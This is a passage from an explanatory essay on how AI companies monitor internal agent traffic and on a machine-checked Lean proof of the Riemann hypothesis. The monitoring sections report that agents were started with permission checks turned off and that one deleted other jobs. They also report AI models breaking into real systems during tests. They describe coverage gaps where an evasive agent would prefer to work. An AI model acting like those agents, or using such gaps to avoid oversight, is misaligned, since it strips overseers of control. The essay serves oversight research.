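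Reading 50 million transcripts a week at two minutes each would take about 42,000 people working full time, and 100 million would take about 83,000. Two minutes is optimistic for the transcript of a long coding session. The companies chose to run this many agents, but at this volume people cannot realistically read every transcript.

However, volume does not explain why people read only 50 of the 100,000 flagged transcripts. At half an hour each, 50 transcripts take 25 hours, less than one person's working week. Anthropic could pay for many more readers, so it must think that most of the other flags are not worth reading, which is a claim about the filter's accuracy.

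OpenAI's main evidence that its monitor works is that it flagged every transcript employees had independently reported, as well as behaviour nobody had reported. GovAI replies that this is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. Suppose employees had reported 20 cases and the monitor had caught them all. We could then be 95% confident that it catches at least 86% of the kind of misbehaviour employees notice, but we would not know how often it catches subtler kinds.

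Anthropic also argues that a model would have to think about its plan many times to cause a catastrophe, and that a monitor would probably catch it at least once. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discusses this argument in *Anthropic Risk Report*. It could work even if the monitor reads only a small share of transcripts. If a plan shows up in 1,000 transcripts and the monitor reads one in 500, the chance that it reads at least one of the 1,000 is about 86%.

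Zvi is sceptical, partly because the monitors already find misbehaviour that the company tolerates, and the signs of a dangerous plan might look much the same. The argument also depends on the monitor recognising the plan. A monitor that misses a plan once may miss it every time, and it has only one chance to catch a single destructive command.

### Traffic that no monitor reads

ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a cybersecurity blog, sets out how much of Anthropic's internal traffic the monitors read. The figures describe the system as it was in July.

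| Internal traffic | Share the monitors read |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answers from common agent set-ups | all |
| Reasoning and answers with signs of tool use | 5% |
| Consequential actions by common coding agents | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% |
| Everything else | 0.02%, inconsistently |

In the first two rows, the monitor sees only what the model wrote, not what the model was responding to, so it may struggle to tell whether a user asked for an action. According to ai.rud.is, the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of misalignment risk all happened in the traffic sampled at 0.2%.

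Coverage at OpenAI appears to be higher. *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI’s Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) gives an outside estimate that 99.2% of traffic from Codex, the company's coding agent, was eligible for monitoring. For other internal agents running on strong models, the estimate was roughly 75% to 94%, with substantial uncertainty. An agent that wanted to avoid the monitors would have a reason to work in the roughly 6% to 25% of this traffic that was not eligible.

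Outside testers have found weaknesses in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's monitoring systems. Rein and Kaufman (2026) report the weaknesses at OpenAI in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports those at Anthropic, none of which severely undermined the company's main safety claims.

An Anthropic employee whose AI use was neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of these deleted a large number of other jobs. People found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this without a record. The company says new controls would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping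 the permission checks.

A monitor that is switched off produces no flags, which can look as if it found no problems. From May 2025 to April 2026, the software that blocks dangerous biological requests was off for about 50,000 outside workers who rate and test Anthropic's models. The same setting turned off the record of flags, so for eleven months there were no flags to review. Anthropic later scanned the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse.

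Monitoring of tests on new models also had gaps. In July 2026 Anthropic discovered three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The company looked for them only after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of test transcripts. In August staff found a fourth incident, from January, while collecting transcripts to share with METR.

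Zvi asks whether a company that overlooked this for so long would notice a misaligned model. The incidents happened in tests, which Anthropic monitored less closely than its coding agents. They are strong evidence that serious misbehaviour can happen outside the traffic its monitors read, but only weak evidence about how well the monitors work on that traffic.

The search that followed was also too large to do without software. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. Reading all 481 million at two minutes each would have taken 7,700 people a year of full-time work. The search found the same four incidents. By the end of August, Anthropic had also extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its strongest agents.

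### Reviewers nobody has tested

Both companies test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain the kind of harm a misaligned agent might do. Anthropic reports how often the monitors flag these transcripts. GovAI points out that Anthropic doesn't report how many of the flagged transcripts then reach a person, which matters because the filter can throw out a transcript that the monitor was right to flag.

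We know even less about what people do with the transcripts they receive. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the human reviewers at either company. Anthropic acknowledges that it did not extensively evaluate the summaries or the human review, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work. A reviewer who relies on an AI summary may never see the detail that made the transcript suspicious.

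The closest evidence comes from a different kind of review at Anthropic, in which AI monitors check the tasks used to train models and people decide what to do about flagged tasks. In some cases people wrongly dismissed the flags as false positives, and flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. The company is making it harder for people to dismiss a flag.

Anthropic had been producing training tasks faster than it could vet them. In April it stopped all changes to the tasks in use for about a month while it rebuilt the process. During the pause it flagged more than 10% of the tasks for problems and reinstated them only after fixing them. Anthropic dealt with the excess by producing fewer tasks, one option that the argument from volume leaves out.

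### From flag to remedy

Pistillo and colleagues divide the delay between an agent's action and a remedy into three parts: from the action to the flag, from the flag to human review, and from the review to the remedy. In one incident at OpenAI, the monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run wasn't killed for another two and a half hours. An agent that acts every ten seconds could take 900 actions in that time. Almost 90% of the delay came after the review began, so a faster monitor would have done little to shorten it.

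Anthropic says its reviews almost always happen within a week of the transcript, and within a few days when a model is newly in use. Reviews at that pace can reveal that agents repeatedly misbehave in some way, but they come far too late to stop an agent from deleting something.

For urgent cases, companies need software that blocks actions as they happen. Pistillo and colleagues object that such software usually blocks one action at a time, so the agent can look for a way around the block. After the July incidents, Anthropic built a version for its tests that also ends the task and alerts a person. This largely answers the objection, as long as the software detects the dangerous action.

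A sudden rise in flags could overwhelm the reviewers. Pistillo and colleagues give the example of an incident that produces 5,000 flags while people keep reading 50 transcripts a week. Clearing the backlog would take 100 weeks, or almost two years. Meanwhile, the agents could continue to cause damage and trigger more flags.

Anthropic's monitors raise 100,000 flags in an ordinary week, and a filter removes nearly all of them. Volume would become a problem if 5,000 flags survived the filter. Reading them at half an hour each would take 2,500 hours. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work this year, and a group that size could finish in about 17 hours per person. But the engineers would be new to the work, and tired beginners are likely to miss things.

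Reviewers may not have to read all 5,000 flags, since flags from one incident probably have a common cause. Reading a few dozen might be enough to justify stopping the agents. A company could also decide in advance how many unread flags will trigger an automatic pause. Without such a rule, the person on duty has to choose between halting expensive work and letting it continue while flags go unread.

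A long backlog could also lead companies to let AI agents resolve flags without human review, for example by ending jobs or removing access. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report those cases separately. Otherwise, the average delay could fall just because people had stopped reviewing those flags.

### Measuring the whole chain

The chain can perform badly even when each stage looks good. Suppose monitors read 90% of the traffic and flag 90% of the attacks in it. The filter keeps 80% of those flagged attacks, and reviewers recognise 90% of the attacks that reach them. The chain then catches 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 58%, of attacks, but a company that published only the monitors' detection rate would report 90%.

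Pistillo and colleagues propose planting flaws, such as a code change with a backdoor, across all agent activity and counting how many get past both the monitors and the human reviewers. Unmonitored traffic would need planted flaws too, or the test would miss the gaps in coverage. With 100 planted flaws, the measured share that gets through would be accurate to within about ten percentage points.

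GovAI proposes that companies report each stage separately: the share of output that monitors read in each type of use, the share of synthetic attacks that reach people, the share of those that people escalate, and the time from attack to detection. The two proposals work best together, because GovAI's figures show where attacks get through and a single figure shows how much gets through overall. GovAI adds that synthetic attacks have to resemble real ones, which is hard to ensure when nobody has seen the most worrying kind. Pistillo and colleagues also warn that tests like theirs probably overstate detection, because people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test.

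Companies have a legitimate reason not to publish everything. Anthropic omitted details of some weaknesses from its public Risk Report to keep them out of search engines and future models' training data. Pistillo and colleagues would let companies report confidentially to the government, and want independent assessors to check the reports. Apollo has tested both companies' software for approving agents' actions, so it could gain work from such a requirement. Currently, the companies choose what to disclose and how to measure it, and nobody outside can calculate the 58% in the example from what they publish.

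### Decisions that stay with people

In August, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that it did most of a task from a general request, while people supervised and approved the result. People still make the most consequential decisions at both companies, such as whether to release a model. Pistillo and colleagues ask companies to list the decisions they will not hand over to AI, and suggest including large training runs, new internal uses of a model and any weakening of the oversight of agents. Anthropic has said it is considering mandatory human approval for certain decisions, but has not said which ones.

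The argument from volume barely applies to decisions about starting large training runs or releasing models, because a company makes few of them. People have time to study each one, even if they can't read every transcript. The pressure to delegate these decisions comes from the slowness of human review. If people take a week to decide, every agent waiting for the decision is held up, and a competitor may go ahead in the meantime.

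A signature alone would not show that a person had made the decision, especially when experts often choose the option their agent prefers. Pistillo and colleagues propose giving the people in charge some deliberately flawed agent recommendations and reporting how many they reject. They also want companies to disclose every case where an agent made a decision the company had reserved for people.

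## Machine-checked proofs too long to read

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. He found the proof with Claude. It takes up 175,187 files and about 17 million lines, which one person reading ten lines a minute would need about 14 years of full-time work to finish. Nobody has done so, and mathematicians did not rely on a sample. They have good reason to trust the result because software checked every step and people checked what those steps prove.

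### From statement to accepted proof

Alpöge wrote no conventional paper. He released the proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Here is a complete theorem in Lean:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

Everything before `:=` is the statement. It means that if p and q are both true (an assumption named h), then q and p are both true. The rest is the proof, which pairs the second half of h with the first. Lean checks that the second half of h proves q, that the first half proves p, and that the pair matches the statement. If the author had written `⟨h.1, h.2⟩`, the first piece would prove p where the statement needs q, and Lean would reject the proof. A clerk could do this check by comparing symbols, without knowing what p and q stand for.

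A long proof consists of a vast number of steps about as simple as this one. Authors write shorter instructions, which one part of Lean expands into the full proof. A small program called the kernel then checks that proof against a fixed set of rules, and Lean rejects any proof that fails.

Lean's kernel checks each step of a proof against its rules, so the check doesn't depend on trusting the proof's author. The kernel doesn't rely on the rest of Lean either. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), calls the part that expands the instructions "untrusted by design". The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberate attempts to mislead, and recommends the strictest checks for them. A kernel can have bugs. But a persuasive author can't change its rules, whereas an AI judge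 can be persuaded to give a wrong answer and may share the mistakes of the model it grades.

### Four things to establish

The kernel can check that a statement follows from Lean's basic assumptions, but not that it is the statement mathematicians care about. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard from eight days before Alpöge's release, lists four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers all four. Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics, with more than 100,000 definitions from over 700 contributors.

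**Does the formal statement mean the right thing?** Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis fits on two lines. It concerns the zeta function, whose zeros are closely tied to the primes. The hypothesis is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted this definition, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described it in a journal. The person who first added it to mathlib did so "just for fun", before any proof existed, so nobody could have written it to suit one.

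Such statements are easy to get wrong. Buzzard gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The theorem is about positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts the faulty version as a meaningful statement. This mistake would soon be noticed, because attempts to prove the false statement would fail. A statement that is accidentally too easy is more dangerous, because attempts to prove it will succeed.

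**Does the code compile?** Dozens of people ran Alpöge's files through Lean without errors and obtained the same exported proof.

A proof that Lean accepts may not prove the intended statement. An author could redefine the zeta function and prove something trivial under the same name. The communities therefore put the statement in a separate file that uses only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it. An author could also add the Riemann hypothesis as an assumption and then prove it in one line. Lean can list every assumption behind a theorem, and Rubinstein found only the three standard ones behind Alpöge's (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

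**Is the checking software sound?** This question was harder to answer, because a false proof had passed Lean's kernel four months earlier.

### A false proof that passed two checkers

In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers. The disproof exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. It also passed nanoda, an independent checker written in a different programming language, because Kumar's copy of nanoda was a week old and still had a separate bug. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after someone reported the kernel bug.

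Lawrence Paulson, a computer scientist who works on a different proof assistant, took this as evidence against relying on extra checkers. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he said he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a kernel. Two days later, de Moura reported that an AI system from OpenAI had found more bugs in Lean's kernel and that nanoda had caught all of them. These bugs came from a deliberate search rather than a published proof, but they show that a second checker can help.

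A second proof checker helps most if its programmers worked separately from those who wrote the first. The checker lean4lean had the same bug as Lean's official kernel because it had copied that part of the design.

Lean's developers have since proved that a checker is correct. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it can't accept a proof of a false statement, assuming that ordinary set theory is consistent. Claude wrote both the program and the proof under Joachim Breitner's close supervision. A bug in the software that turns con-leche into a running program could still cause a wrong answer, so Breitner also had AI translate it into Rust, and an error would now have to get past both versions.

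Both accepted Alpöge's proof, as did the official kernel and several other checkers. Con-leche was the fastest, at just over three minutes on a large computer (Sutherland 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, so the AI that helped write the proof also helped test it. This does not matter here because the verdicts came from the checkers, not from Claude. Both mathematicians also published what they ran so that others could repeat it. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had asked it to.

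### Why a sample would not have helped

A single false step can make a proof worthless, whereas a party to a lawsuit can miss 20% of the relevant documents and still have done an acceptable search. Nanoda checked 1,484,729 definitions and theorems behind Alpöge's results in 28 minutes. If one were wrong, a person who read 300 of them at random would have a 0.02% chance of finding it. Even if that person found no errors in the 300, there could still be almost 15,000 in the full set.

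People focused on the few lines that determine what was proved. Those lines depend on a lot of earlier work. Alpöge proved five related statements, and the file containing them draws on about 51,700 definitions and theorems in Mathlib. Mathlib's contributors built this material over years, and every later proof can use it. Reviewing a definition once for thousands of proofs is a much better use of an expert's time than reading one step of one proof.

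The older way of checking long proofs is slow and less reliable. On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. One expert had already spent months on the draft. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that within about eight hours, several readers who had used AI models to check the draft had told Vakil of problems.

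### When the statement is long too

Few theorems have a two-line statement that experts vetted years in advance. In 2026 the company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite groups. To know what Axiom's system proved, someone has to read about 5,600 lines of definitions, most of them in a library written by AI. When Buzzard wrote his post, he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions carefully.

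At one line a minute, reading those definitions would take about 93 hours. That is a modest amount of work for a theorem of this importance, so volume is a poor reason to skip it. But AI is producing definitions ever faster, and de Moura mentions proposals for libraries of more than a billion lines. If even 2% of such a library were definitions, reading them at the same pace would take over 300,000 hours.

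A paper described as "checked in Lean" may also have a main theorem that Lean never checked. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. Buzzard reports that in around 38 of those, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw the code beside the paper could easily assume so.

A written proof and its Lean version can also differ. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that this happened with a result OpenAI announced about the equations of fluid flow. When AI translates a written argument into Lean, it can change the argument until the kernel accepts it. The theorem is still proved if its Lean statement is right, but the written argument may be wrong. The paper also proves that no program could resolve every ambiguity in written mathematics.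 That result covers all possible texts, so a mathematician can still check a particular statement. Alpöge's release had no written proof for the Lean version to differ from.

### Programs with an exact specification

The same method works for software. A programmer writes a specification, an exact statement of what the program must do, and then proves that the program meets it. The proof covers every possible input, not only the ones someone tests. Con-leche suits this method well because its most important requirement, that it never accept a proof of a false statement, can be stated in one sentence.

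A specification can be true of a program and still leave out most of what people want. *Formal*, a tool for checking code with Lean, gives the example of a function that wraps a position around a ring, as a clock turns 13 into 1. The specification requires the result to be at least zero and smaller than the size of the ring, but a function that always returned zero would also pass. An AI agent writes both the specification and the proof, so a user who hasn't read either one learns very little from the word "verified". The proof also concerns a model of the function written in Lean, not the real code. To link the two, the tool compares their answers on a small sample of inputs, five in this example.

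Larger programs often have no complete specification. Leangineering's *I built the RealWorld app in Lean 4* (2026) describes a blogging website written entirely in Lean. The author used a standard set of tests to define what the site should do, and proved only a few properties.

A wrong specification would do more damage in a benefits agency. Suppose Australia's Department of Human Services had specified that its program must divide a person's yearly income evenly across fortnights and bill them for any difference. Programmers could have proved that the program did exactly this for every recipient. The person in the earlier example, who owed nothing, would still have received a bill for A$6,435. The error was in the rule, and people could have found it by reading one sentence and asking a lawyer, as some officials did.

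Most of the work in the earlier cases has no exact specification. Nobody can define hate speech, medically necessary care or the best applicant with a formula that everyone affected would accept. Parts of the work may have one. For example, "never writes outside this folder" is exact enough to prove about the software that limits an AI agent, but "does what the user meant" is not.

### Certain but not understood

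On the day of the release, Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three new AI-assisted results by how well people had digested them. The first has a proof people can read, and the second has a paper whose strategy is broadly clear but which needs rewriting. The Riemann proof came last. Alpöge himself has not yet mastered much of the mathematics it uses, and a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages.

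Many theorems begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", and mathematicians can now drop that condition without understanding the proof. But they also read proofs to learn methods they can use elsewhere and to see why a result holds. Someone who works through an argument may also notice that the statement isn't quite the one they wanted, which the kernel doesn't check.

Some of this understanding may come fairly soon. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a proof of the same five statements in 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. Rubinstein checked it with six kernels, and all of them accepted it. Sernau's group also posted a 300,000-line edition meant to be easier to read. Rubinstein is writing a guide for people, with help from three AI systems. Its November draft has 265 pages and still depends on 13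 hypotheses that it doesn't prove.

Some mathematicians are uneasy about producing proofs first and explanations later. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, are optimistic about AI but warn that a badly run rush to put all of mathematics into Lean would probably do lasting damage. For a single theorem, a late explanation does little harm, because the proof will still be there when someone works out why it succeeds. But a person whose benefits have stopped needs an explanation before the deadline to appeal.
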